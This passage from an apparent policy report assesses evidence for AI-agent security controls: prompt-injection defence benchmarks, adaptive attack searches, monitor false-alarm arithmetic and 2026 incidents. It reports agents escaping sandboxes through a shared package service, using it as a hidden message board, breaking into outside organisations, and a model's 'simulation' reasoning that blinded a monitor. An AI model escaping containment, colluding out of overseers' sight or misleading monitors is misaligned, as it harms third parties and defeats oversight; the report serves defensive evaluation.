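Narisetty and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one control, on one weak model, with one attack design. They suspect that the wording meant to persuade the rule-writing model also made the attack less persuasive to the agent, so the 2.6% may reflect "a weak attack as much as a strong defense". They did not try an automatically optimised attack, or one that reached its goal using only permitted tools. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and they work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools on the same principle as Progent, so they have an interest in the result.

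Narisetty and colleagues didn't try the adaptive attack on the agent without Progent. A success rate far below the standard attack's 25.8% would have confirmed that the adaptive attack was weak, while a similar rate would have meant that the low rate with Progent was mostly due to Progent.

Two other tests also found low success rates against Progent. Progent's developers attacked the rule-writing model itself, using GPT-4o, and reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Ma and colleagues used a stronger search than Narisetty and colleagues and succeeded 7.7% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. On that model, five controls had held the fixed attack near zero, and AutoDojo raised the success rate against all of them except Progent. Three groups have now tested Progent on three models and found rates below 10%, which is more persuasive than any of the tests alone.

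A plausible reason for the difference is that an attacker can often get past a filter by rewording a message, but to get past rules about actions, the attacker has to reach the goal through actions the rules allow or get the rules changed. Ma and colleagues found that Progent, DRIFT and a third control called ROPE held attack success to 11% or less even on the most open-ended requests. On many of those requests, Progent and DRIFT only allow the agent to read, so it can't carry out the attacker's action however the attacker phrases it.

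Such restrictions also stop some legitimate work. In tests by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many language model calls per task. Ma and colleagues measured a smaller loss of at most 7 points when there was no attack. CaMeL, which separates instructions from data, was the most effective control overall in their tests, but it caused the largest loss of ordinary work on four of the five models.

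### When a search finds nothing

A successful attack proves that a control can fail, but an unsuccessful search for one could mean either that the control was strong or that the search was weak.

The choice of search method can greatly change the result. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, one method succeeded in 24.1% of attacks on Qwen3-4B and another in 45.2%. Stronger language models also wrote more effective attacks, while some models with safety training refused to write any. A careless tester could record such a refusal as a success for the control.

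Ma and colleagues ran four earlier adaptive methods against DataFilter, with as many tries at the target as AutoDojo had. The best of them succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary fixed attack and 33.4% for AutoDojo. A developer who had used only the four earlier methods could have made the true but misleading claim that DataFilter held up under adaptive attack. Ma and colleagues recall a precedent in image recognition, where researchers broke thirteen defences that had already been through adaptive tests.

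Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026), in *RAISED*, handled this problem well. Their method trains a model to behave the same way whether or not the text it reads contains an injection. On AgentDojo, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on the Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried PISmith, which automatically improves its attacks by rewarding the ones that work. For most combinations of model and defence, the reward stayed at zero throughout.

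A search of this kind needs some reward before it can improve. Suppose that one in a thousand of its early attacks would succeed. The chance that 200 independent attempts all fail is:

(1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

The search would then usually end without a single success, so the reward would provide no guidance on which attacks to build on. An attacker who started with a better idea might soon find an attack that works much more often.

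Dhouib and colleagues chose not to report these runs as 0% success under adaptive attack, writing that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". They claim only that their method resists fixed attacks, and call its resistance to adaptive ones an open question.

A failed search can provide some evidence that a control works if testers first show that the search succeeds elsewhere. They can run it on the same agent without the control, and on a control that others have already broken. If it fails in those tests too, the testers have learned only that the search is weak. If it succeeds in them but fails against the new control with the same budget, the control probably made a difference, at least against attackers no more capable than that search.

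## Does the result hold for other models, tools and workplaces?

A company that buys a control will rarely run it in the setting where it was tested. The company may use another language model, connect different tools, write its own rules and give the agent different work. External validity is the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in others. A control can fail because an attacker has studied it, but it can also fail without a clever attacker because the new workplace lacks something the control relied on.

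### What changes between deployments

Besides the differences that NIST lists in question 2(b), companies differ in the people involved. Each difference can weaken a control or strengthen it:

| What differs | How the control could lose effect | How it could gain effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The new model ignores warnings that the old one followed, or writes worse rules for the control | The new model follows the control's instructions more closely |
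| Scaffold | It carries out some actions without calling the control | It shows the control steps that the old scaffold hid |
| Tools and permissions | A general tool, such as a command shell, can do things that rules for narrow tools never mention | The agent has fewer tools, so an attacker can do less with it |
| Policy author | A busy administrator writes looser rules than the developer did | Somebody who knows the business writes more precise rules |
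| Task mix | More tasks involve sending, paying or deleting, so the rules have to permit these actions | Most tasks only involve reading |
| Users | They make vague requests or paste in text from strangers | They say exactly what they want |
| Approvers and monitors | They get too many requests to read each one | They know the work and have time to check |

### Progent and CaMeL on harder tasks

Progent and CaMeL both did well on AgentDojo. Li and colleagues then ran them on AgentDyn's replanning tasks with four models:

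| Model | Tasks completed, no control | Tasks completed, Progent | Attack success, no control | Attack success, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 6.7% | 37.8% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0% | 13.3% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 3.3% | 11.9% | 0.5% |

With CaMeL, the agent completed no tasks and no attack succeeded, whichever model it used.

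Progent's protection carried over to the new tasks, but the agent's usefulness did not. On average, the agent completed 12% of its tasks with Progent and 44% without it. The loss varied widely by model. With Progent, GPT-4o completed one-eighth as many tasks as it did without it, and Gemini completed almost half as many. The low attack success rates are also weaker evidence of protection than they would be on AgentDojo, because the agent did so little overall.

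Li and colleagues attribute the losses to how each control works. Progent's rule-writing model must judge about 33 tools per task, compared with about 20 in AgentDojo. Mistakes accumulate over a long task until Progent has blocked almost every useful tool. CaMeL can't add steps to its program after a task starts.

CaMeL also depends on whoever writes its policies. Ma and colleagues left it out of their AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies written for each environment. AgentDojo scores can't show how well a company will write its own policies.

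We can't tell from these results which change caused the worse results, because AgentDyn also has longer tasks, helpful instructions and more realistic web pages. Li and colleagues also focused on older models, because newer ones were probably trained on the benchmark's standard attack wording. The attack success rates are therefore a poor guide to current models.

A control's effect on how many tasks an agent completes can vary within one benchmark. When Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, the agent completed 31.9% of its banking tasks under attack both with and without Progent. On the Slack tasks, completion fell from 47.5% to 20.8% with Progent. A bank would therefore draw a different conclusion from this experiment than a firm that works mainly by chat.

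### One control on several models

The effect of spotlighting, the text-marking defence, can depend heavily on the model. On AgentDyn, 11.9% of attacks succeeded against each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B when no control was used. With spotlighting, the rate fell to 3.8% on Claude and rose to 14.9% on Llama. The fall is far too large to be chance, but the rise could be, since it amounts to about 16 more successes in 560 cases. Even so, Llama clearly did not get the benefit seen with Claude.

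Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, found a similar spread among agents that work by running typed commands in a command shell. They tested three prompt-based controls, each on five models. The best one tells the agent to follow only the user's original instruction and repeats this after every step. It reduced average attack success from 58.2% to 14.3%. Another control paraphrases whatever the agent reads to remove anything that sounds like a command. It lowered the average by 16.3 percentage points but raised attack success on two models, by 2.5 and 4.9 points.

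The effect on useful work varied even more. The best of these controls raised task completion under attack by 42.4 points on one Gemini model but lowered it by 16.9 points on a Gemma model. The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain because some models faced different sets of tasks with the control than without it.

A model's competence can also distort a comparison. Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to disregard planted instructions. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, this training cut attack success by 74%, from 29.6% to 7.8%. On AgentDyn, it cut the rate by only about 25%, from 11.9% to 9.0%. But the ordinary Llama agent completed 10% of AgentDyn's tasks, while the retrained one completed 55%. The ordinary agent may not have been capable enough to carry out some of the attacks, which would make the training look less protective than it was.

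### Moving to another scaffold

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Matters*, dealt with this problem by giving the agent a harmless version of every attacked task. If the agent failed at both, they put the failure down to incompetence and left it out of the security score. They tested six scaffolds for web-browsing agents, each with seven models. The table gives the share of attacks resisted for two of the models and three of the scaffolds:

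| Model | Agent-E | Skyvern 1.0 | Skyvern 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 61.9% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.2% | 91.6% | 77.6% |

Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the seven models with Skyvern 1.0 but the least resistant with Agent-E. GPT-4o was the least resistant with Skyvern 1.0 but the second most resistant with Agent-E. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model. A buyer therefore can't reliably predict a combination's score by adjusting the model's average score for the scaffold's average score.

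*HarnessRisk* (Bai, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of variation in office and administrative work. Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 12.6% of the time with the Nanobot scaffold, 23.8% with Hermes and 54.7% with OpenClaw. With OpenClaw, the agent explicitly flagged a security risk in 92.2% of runs, so it often recognised a danger and then did what the attacker wanted. A company that relies on such warnings needs a person or software to act on them.

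Testing on a weaker model may hide part of this variation. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that the choice of scaffold affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones. Competence doesn't predict safety well on this benchmark either. With the same scaffold, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 97.2% on competence, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

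An agent can also appear safer on a new scaffold because it does little useful work. In *Boiling the Frog* (2026), attack success on GPT-5.3 Codex fell from 23.1% to 3.8% when the model ran on a different scaffold, but the agent then rarely made the harmless changes users asked for. It scored 0.6% on a measure that rewards both safety and useful work.

Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack in which the attack had succeeded and replayed them in two commercial scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 22.4% succeeded again. The change of scaffold probably accounts for only part of the drop, because some attacks might have failed on a second try with the original scaffold, and one of the models, GPT-4o-mini, completed no more than about a fifth of its tasks in the commercial ones.

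All these comparisons change the scaffold without adding a separate control. They show that the risk a control must address varies greatly, but they don't measure whether the control's effect also varies.

### When the tools change

Progent and CaMeL were designed for agents that call named tools such as "send email", with the recipient and the text in separate fields. Nguyen and colleagues adapted both ideas to a command shell, where a single line of text can read a file, change it and send it elsewhere. For each of five models, they ran 200 cases without a control and the same 200 with each adaptation. Neither adaptation clearly reduced attack success on any model. With Progent's rules, the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini went from 46.5% to 43.0%, while the share of tasks it completed fell from 54.0% to 17.0%.

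This looks like a serious failure of external validity, but there are three reasons for caution. First, Nguyen and colleagues wrote the adaptations themselves and say that their conclusions don't extend to every version of CaMeL or Progent. Second, they count an agent as compromised once planted text influences its actions or decisions, so an agent that tried to upload a password and was blocked could still count as a success for the attacker, even though the control had prevented the harm. Third, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 6.5% to 27.1% with Progent's rules, but the starting figure may be too low because the model's low rates in the main experiment came from runs that a spending limit had cut short.

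Filters depend on tools in a different way, because each tool returns text in its own format. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of planted instructions after wrapping text in JSON, a common format for returning data, or surrounding it with padding. These changes mainly made the detectors flag more harmless text. An office could therefore see more false alarms after connecting a new calendar service, even if no employee or attacker behaved differently.

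### Predicting the result at a new site

Suppose testers run 100 attacks against the office agent's approval rule at each of ten companies. The block rate, the share of attacks that the rule stops, averages 95% across the ten companies. An eleventh company wants to know what block rate to expect. These numbers are invented.

Block rates can't exceed 100%, so statisticians convert them to log-odds, a scale with no upper or lower limit:

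log-odds of 95% = ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94

Let the standard deviation between sites be 1.0 on this scale. Let the standard error of the average, which measures how precisely the testers know it, be 0.35. The new site's result is uncertain both because sites differ and because the average isn't exact:

combined standard deviation = √(1.0² + 0.35²) = 1.06

With ten sites, the usual multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.31 instead of the familiar 1.96, because ten sites give only a rough idea of how much sites vary:

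2.94 ± 2.31 × 1.06 = 0.49 to 5.39

In percentages, this prediction interval runs from about 62% to 99.5%. About 380 of every 1,000 attacks get through at the low end, and about 5 at the high end.

A vendor might instead publish the confidence interval for the average, which runs from about 90% to 98%. That interval estimates how well the rule does on average across all sites, but a company buying the control needs to know how well it will do at its own site.

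Testing more sites narrows the first interval much less than the second:

| Sites tested | Interval for the average | Interval for a new site |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% to 99% | 35% to 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% to 98% | 62% to 99.5% |
| 20 | 92% to 97% | 68% to 99.4% |
| 100 | 94% to 96% | 72% to 99.3% |

With 100 sites, the testers would know the average almost exactly, but the new company could still see anything from 72% upwards because companies really do differ. The only way to narrow that range is to find out what causes the differences. For instance, the testers might find that most of the poor results came from one model or from offices that use a command shell. A company could then look at the results for sites like its own.

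The calculation assumes that the log-odds follow a bell curve and that the new company resembles a random draw from the same population as the ten. If the ten were all small software firms, the interval would be of little use to a hospital.

### When almost every action is harmless

A monitor's false alarms can make it useless in an ordinary office even if it did well in a test. Suppose that an office's agents take 10,000 actions a day. A monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and only 1% of harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real depends on the base rate, which is how common harmful actions are:

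share of alarms that are real = harmful actions flagged ÷ all actions flagged

| Harmful actions per 10,000 | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 50 | 98.9% |
| 100 | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 10 | 9 | 100 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 100 | 0.9% |

The first row resembles a test set in which half the cases are attacks. In an office with ten harmful actions a day, the same monitor would raise about 109 alarms, 100 of them false. For half the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag at most about 0.09% of harmless actions, or one in 1,100.

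If the monitor blocks whatever it flags, its false-deny rate is the share of these alarms that are false. That rate is 1.1% in the first row and 91.7% in the third, although the monitor is equally accurate in both. A false-deny rate measured on a test set full of attacks therefore doesn't apply to an office where attacks are rare.

### The people who approve

In many designs a person decides what to do about each alarm, and a person has only so much time. Suppose that the reviewer in the office with ten harmful actions a day can check 40 requests carefully. The reviewer picks 40 of the 109 at random, judges them all correctly and approves the rest unread. Of the nine harmful actions that the monitor flags, the reviewer stops about 3.3:

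9 × 40 ÷ 109 = 3.3

The approval step therefore stops 33% of the day's harmful actions. A reviewer with time for all 109 requests would stop 90% with the same software and rule.

A less sensitive monitor could stop more harmful actions here. If the company set the monitor to flag 80% of harmful actions and 0.5% of harmless ones, the reviewer would receive 58 requests and stop about 5.5 harmful actions instead of 3.3. The more sensitive setting would still score better in a test of the monitor alone.

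Real reviewers may skim every request, grow careless over the day or lack the knowledge to judge what they see. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, warns that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. An employee reviewing a request to send a file to an unfamiliar address may lack all three.

Benchmarks mostly don't measure how often a real employee with forty approval requests waiting would notice the harmful one. Agents on AgentDyn often stopped to ask the user to confirm a step, so Li and colleagues instructed them to finish every task without asking. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Progent's developers instead ran their adaptive tests with a simulated user who approves everything, which is a sensible worst case for testing the software but doesn't measure how real users respond.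 Narisetty and colleagues propose that testers at least record how often a control asks for approval, which would give a buyer some idea of the workload.

A company could measure the rest itself by planting harmless imitations of bad requests in the normal queue and counting how many its reviewers refuse. It should do this on both busy and quiet days, and keep the imitations rare, because reviewers who see one every few minutes may stay more alert than usual.

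### Tests designed to generalise

The most direct test is to run every model in every environment, with and without the control, and compare the control's effect across combinations. With five models, four environments and 200 cases per combination, this takes 8,000 runs. Wu and colleagues tested 42 combinations of scaffold and model, which shows that such a grid is practical, although they had no separate control to switch on and off.

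A second design holds out whole environments, which the developers don't see while they build and tune the control and the testers use only at the end. *When Benchmarks Lie* shows how much this can matter for detectors of malicious prompts. It mainly measures the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. That chance fell from 99.6% when the training and test data came from the same datasets to 91.2% when the researchers held out each dataset entirely, so the detector put the pair in the wrong order 22 times as often.

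A control can also pass this kind of test. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a method that designs safeguards for a particular model and type of work. One of its safeguards, built using AgentDojo, reportedly kept its effect on AgentDyn's unseen tasks without further adjustment. This is the best evidence that controls can sometimes carry over. However, it comes from the method's developers, who created the method because they think fixed defences suit some models and types of work badly.

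Testers also need a stated rule for choosing sites. Nguyen and colleagues compared their controls on the tasks where agents were most vulnerable, because a control's effect can only be measured where attacks succeed. Without a control, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on those tasks and 19.6% of the time on the whole benchmark. They state this rule and warn readers not to apply the reductions in attack success to the whole benchmark. A vendor who lets customers volunteer has no such rule, and the volunteers may be the companies with the best security teams. It would be better to list all customers, group them by size, industry and model, and draw some at random from each group.

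Independent replication removes the developer's influence over these choices. It works best when another team first repeats the original test as closely as possible, then changes one thing at a time. Narisetty and colleagues ran Progent's published code with a different model, so their results are evidence about Progent itself. Nguyen and colleagues changed the tools, the tasks and the code together, which makes a poor result much harder to explain.

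The number of sites a test needs depends on the conclusion:

| Conclusion | Sites needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The control can fail | 1 | A single failure proves it |
| The control helps at this site | 1 | Runs with and without the control at that site are enough |
| The control tends to help | 6, with an improvement at all of them | If help and harm were equally likely, six matching results would occur only 3% of the time |
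| The effect varies by roughly this much | 10 for a rough figure, 30 for a better one | A measured standard deviation of 1.0 could really be 0.7 to 1.8 with ten sites, or 0.8 to 1.3 with thirty |
| At least 90% of sites reach a minimum block rate | 29, all reaching it | 0.9²⁹ is just under 5% |
| At least 95% of sites reach it | 59, all reaching it | 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5% |

The last four rows require sites drawn at random and independent of one another. Twenty offices that use the same model, the same scaffold and a rule file copied from the same vendor could all fail for the same reason, so they may count as little more than one independent site.

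## What can be learned from controls in live use?

When a company uses a control in its own work, the tasks and settings are real, and things go wrong that no tester thought to include. One such failure involved Anthropic's filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which draws on Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, says that from May 2025 until April 2026 the filters didn't run on the platforms that collect human feedback on the models. A setting meant only for internal use had turned them off. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges.

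These filters guard conversations, but a control on an agent's tool calls can fail in the same way. The filters' code could have met its specification and earned a perfect benchmark score, because neither test would have included the setting on that platform. The same setting turned off the logging, so nobody could find the gap by checking the usual records. Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it didn't know about.

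### Ways to collect live evidence

A cautious company can start in observation mode, where the control records its decisions but doesn't enforce them. Running the office agent's approval rule this way for a month would show how many requests employees would have to review. If they also marked the ones flagged by mistake, the company would have a false-deny rate for real work. But the rule would protect nobody during that month, and the company wouldn't learn what the agent does after a refusal.

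In a staged release, the company turns the control on for some teams first. If it picks those teams at random, the others form a comparison group. Comparing the groups quickly shows the control's effect on common events, such as unfinished tasks, but its effect on rare harm takes much longer to measure. Suppose one action in 100,000 does harm without the control, and the control halves this rate. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 47 harmful actions in the group without the control. That requires about 4.7 million actions in each group, or roughly two and a half years at 5,000 actions a day per group.

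A canary is bait with no legitimate use, such as a fake password in a shared folder. An agent that uses it has almost certainly gone somewhere it shouldn't, so false alarms are rare, even in an office where almost every action is harmless. But an unused canary is weak evidence of safety, because an agent can do a lot of damage without using it.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately cause a failure and check whether the other controls respond. For example, they might run a script that tries to contact an outside server from a sandbox that should block outside connections. Because they know how many faults they planted, they can calculate a detection rate and measure how long detection takes. If monitors catch all of 60 planted faults, the 95% upper bound on their miss rate for similar faults is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. A daily test message that the filters should block, sent through every Anthropic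 platform, would probably have exposed the missing filters within a day.

Companies can also record incidents and near misses. US federal guidance of October 2026, as summarised by the National Law Review, defines near misses as events that could foreseeably have become incidents. They can provide a warning while there is still time to act, but only if somebody recognises them.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

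In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, and OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got software packages through an internal service called Artifactory. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents escaped through this service and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July. They were looking for solutions to the test.

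The sandbox's design was at fault because it relied on a shared service that could itself reach the internet, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service. The configuration also contributed, because many sandboxes used the same Artifactory credential. Agents that were supposed to be isolated could therefore leave one another messages in Artifactory without exploiting any flaw.

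The monitoring raised an alarm on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The failure was therefore in the human response to a correct alert.

After the agents' activity knocked Artifactory offline on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential and blocked the flaws it had found. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July. Three blocked attempts were almost no evidence that the repair worked, since they leave a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of:

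1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63%

A reference implementation of the sandbox could have run as designed without revealing the problem. A benchmark of known escape attempts would have missed the unknown flaws. An adaptive test of the whole environment, with the real package service and credentials in place, would have had a better chance of finding them. OpenAI is now building automated tests of this kind.

A benchmark of short tasks that all have solutions would probably have made the sandbox look safer than it was. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test's 898 tasks, but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the message board when they had longer to work on a task.

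### Anthropic's open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Each model's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

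This was a failure of configuration. Even a flawless reference implementation of a closed sandbox would have made no difference, because this one was still connected to the internet. A benchmark score from the same environment wouldn't have revealed the problem without a separate check of the connection. Trying to load an outside web page before each run would have revealed it. Monitoring failed too, since neither company noticed the open connection until July. Anthropic says better checks of the connection and live monitoring could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

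The sentence in the prompt may have made matters worse, because the models often cited the supposed simulation as a reason to continue. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It later withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and concluded that they had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. A company's first explanation of an incident can therefore be incomplete even when it is published in good faith.

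A false police tip resulted instead from a gap in the agent's instructions, as with the calendar invitation that got around a rule about email. Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent Philadelphia police invented information about an unsolved murder. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A program that enforced these instructions perfectly would still have allowed the tip, and a benchmark would have caught the problem only if it tested for harmful form submissions. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached an investigator.

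Much less detail is available about Google and Meta. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists both among four developers that disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised actions in training or tests between July and October, and says that Google's Gemini breached three companies in May. These cases suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. But the article doesn't explain which safeguard failed at either developer, so we can't tell from it whether the design, the configuration or the monitoring was to blame.

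### Replaying an incident

Developers can use the records of an incident to test controls that weren't running at the time. Anthropic did this with auto mode, which checks a coding agent's actions before they run. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 7% of an internal research model's. These percentages don't show how much harm it would have prevented, because one denial early in an attack could prevent more harm than many late ones.

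Anthropic therefore also restarted some runs from the point of denial. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried similar actions and was denied again. The company did only a few of these reruns, but they show how the models act after a denial, which a list of hypothetical denials can't show.

The replay also exposed a weakness in a monitor that reviews records after the event. The monitor flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's written reasoning, but only about 1% when it could. That reasoning repeatedly described the setting as a simulation. A benchmark whose harmful examples contained no such claims would not have revealed the weakness.

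OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It also ran a new test of agents with and without the instructions and scaffold its customers use. With them, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary.

Both companies' replays use real failures, so they are more realistic than invented cases. However, there are only a few, and the developers had studied the failures first. Anthropic says that its new blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably, but it built those monitors after the incidents. The monitors should at least catch these incidents, but incidents that their developers haven't seen would be a fairer test.

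### How long failures went unnoticed

Most of the 2026 failures lasted for months before the company responsible found them:

| Failure | Began | Found or ended | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's missing filters | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months |
| A fourth Anthropic test incident | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | About 3 months |
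| Anthropic's false police tip | 18 July 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 72 days |
| OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days |

Even the shortest delay ended with outside help. Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed the connection by comparing evidence with Hugging Face. Anthropic managed to reach two organisations about its first three incidents, and neither had noticed anything.

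The TechRadar article, whose author co-founded the security company Mitiga, gives two delays that measure different things. It says that the false police tip went undetected for 72 days and that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there. The 72 days match the dates in the police statement, reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, but cover only the time until Anthropic discovered the tip. The police heard about it on 7 October, after 81 days, which is the figure to compare with OpenAI's 84 days.

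The 84-day figure has less support because the article is its only source. OpenAI's technical report is about the Hugging Face incident, so it can't confirm the Australian dates. Companies typically keep logs for 90 days, according to the article, so an 84-day wait would leave an organisation six days to save its evidence.

Such delays make a lack of reported incidents weak evidence that a control works. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an even chance that a control failed somewhere last quarter. If failures come to light within the quarter only 10% of the time, hearing of none lowers that chance from 50% to 47%:

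(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 47%

If 90% of failures came to light in time, the same lack of reported failures would lower the probability that a failure had occurred to 9%. A company that wants credit for a clean record therefore has to show how well it detects failures.

Even a deliberate search can miss incidents. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs missed the one from January. The company later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar or worse severity. It has also extended its monitoring to most internal use of its agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

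### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose a company wants to show that its office agent does harm in fewer than one action in 100,000. The shortcut for a perfect benchmark score, 3 divided by the failure rate, applies here too:

3 ÷ 0.00001 = 300,000

The company therefore needs about 300,000 actions without a failure to support the claim with 95% confidence. If one failure turns up, it needs about 474,000 actions in total. An office whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would reach 300,000 in a month, but the actions must be free of failures, independent and representative.

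An action is clean only if it did no harm, and a lack of complaints doesn't prove that. If failures take 72 days to surface, the latest 720,000 actions in this office can't yet count as clean. If the company eventually detects only half of its failures, it needs twice as many actions to support the same claim.

Actions within one task are rarely independent, because a single misunderstanding can make all of them wrong. Suppose each task has 50 actions and any two have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1, or 5.9, so the company needs about 1.8 million actions, which takes six months. The actions must also resemble the agent's future work, so if the vendor replaces the model halfway through, the earlier ones may no longer be representative.

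The result also describes the whole office, where most actions don't test the control. If ten in every 10,000 actions attempt something harmful, 300,000 actions include only 300 attempts. If the control stops all 300, the upper bound on the share it misses is 1%. If nobody attacks the office, a useless control against attackers could still have no recorded failures.

Engineers ran into the limits of this approach with aircraft software. In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't establish the failure rates that life-critical software needs. By the calculation above, demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure. A thousand computers running day and night would take about 342 years to run that many hours.

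Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed in the same year how little a clean record can predict. Suppose that every failure rate between 0 and 1 seems equally likely before the test. After n clean actions, the chance that the next n will also be clean is:

(n + 1) ÷ (2n + 1) ≈ 1/2

Without other knowledge, 300,000 clean actions justify only even odds that the next 300,000 will also be clean. Better odds require other evidence, such as a proof or a good understanding of the design.

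Combining controls helps, but by an uncertain amount. If two controls each miss one attack in 1,000 and fail independently, both will miss only one in a million. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested a similar assumption of independence in 1986, using 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. Across a million tests, the programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

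AI controls, too, can share causes of failure. At Anthropic, one setting disabled both the filters and the logging. Mythos 5 claimed to be in a simulation during its attack, and that claim also misled the monitor. OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective. A company that follows this advice should still check for shared weaknesses, for example by disabling one control at a time and seeing whether the others catch a planted fault.

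### The limits of incident data

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of incidents and the total amount of work the agents did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving. TechRadar puts the number of unauthorised actions in training and tests at over 80. Neither figure includes the total amount of work, so a buyer can't use either to judge whether such failures are common.

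Anthropic's first review did report the total number of runs. Its three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Those runs were hacking exercises, and the ones that caused harm involved many hours of work, so the rate doesn't apply to an office agent's actions. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic hadn't answered when he asked how many times in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers. For that count to be useful, a company would also need to publish the number of runs, actions and hours for each model and type of task.

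Companies also choose what to disclose, and they can limit what outside investigators examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked outside investigators to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, although its staff had seen warning signs in May and June. OpenAI described those earlier events in its own report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed no information important to their conclusions.

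Anthropic's agreement with METR partly solves this problem by giving investigators access to records from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Without common rules, a developer that searches thoroughly will report more incidents than one that barely looks, and may appear less safe.

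Incident data also usually lack a comparison group. Anthropic accidentally got something close to one when its filters were missing from 133 million exchanges. The company used a model to search those exchanges, and staff who read 92 of the transcripts it flagged found no clearly concerning misuse. If the filters had been running, Anthropic might have credited them with that result.

A company can make a proper comparison by switching a control on for randomly chosen teams, as in a staged release. Leaving some teams unprotected against dangerous actions would be reckless, so in those cases the company could give every team the existing control, add the new one for half of them, and plant the same harmless faults in both groups.

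## How do other fields decide that a safeguard works?

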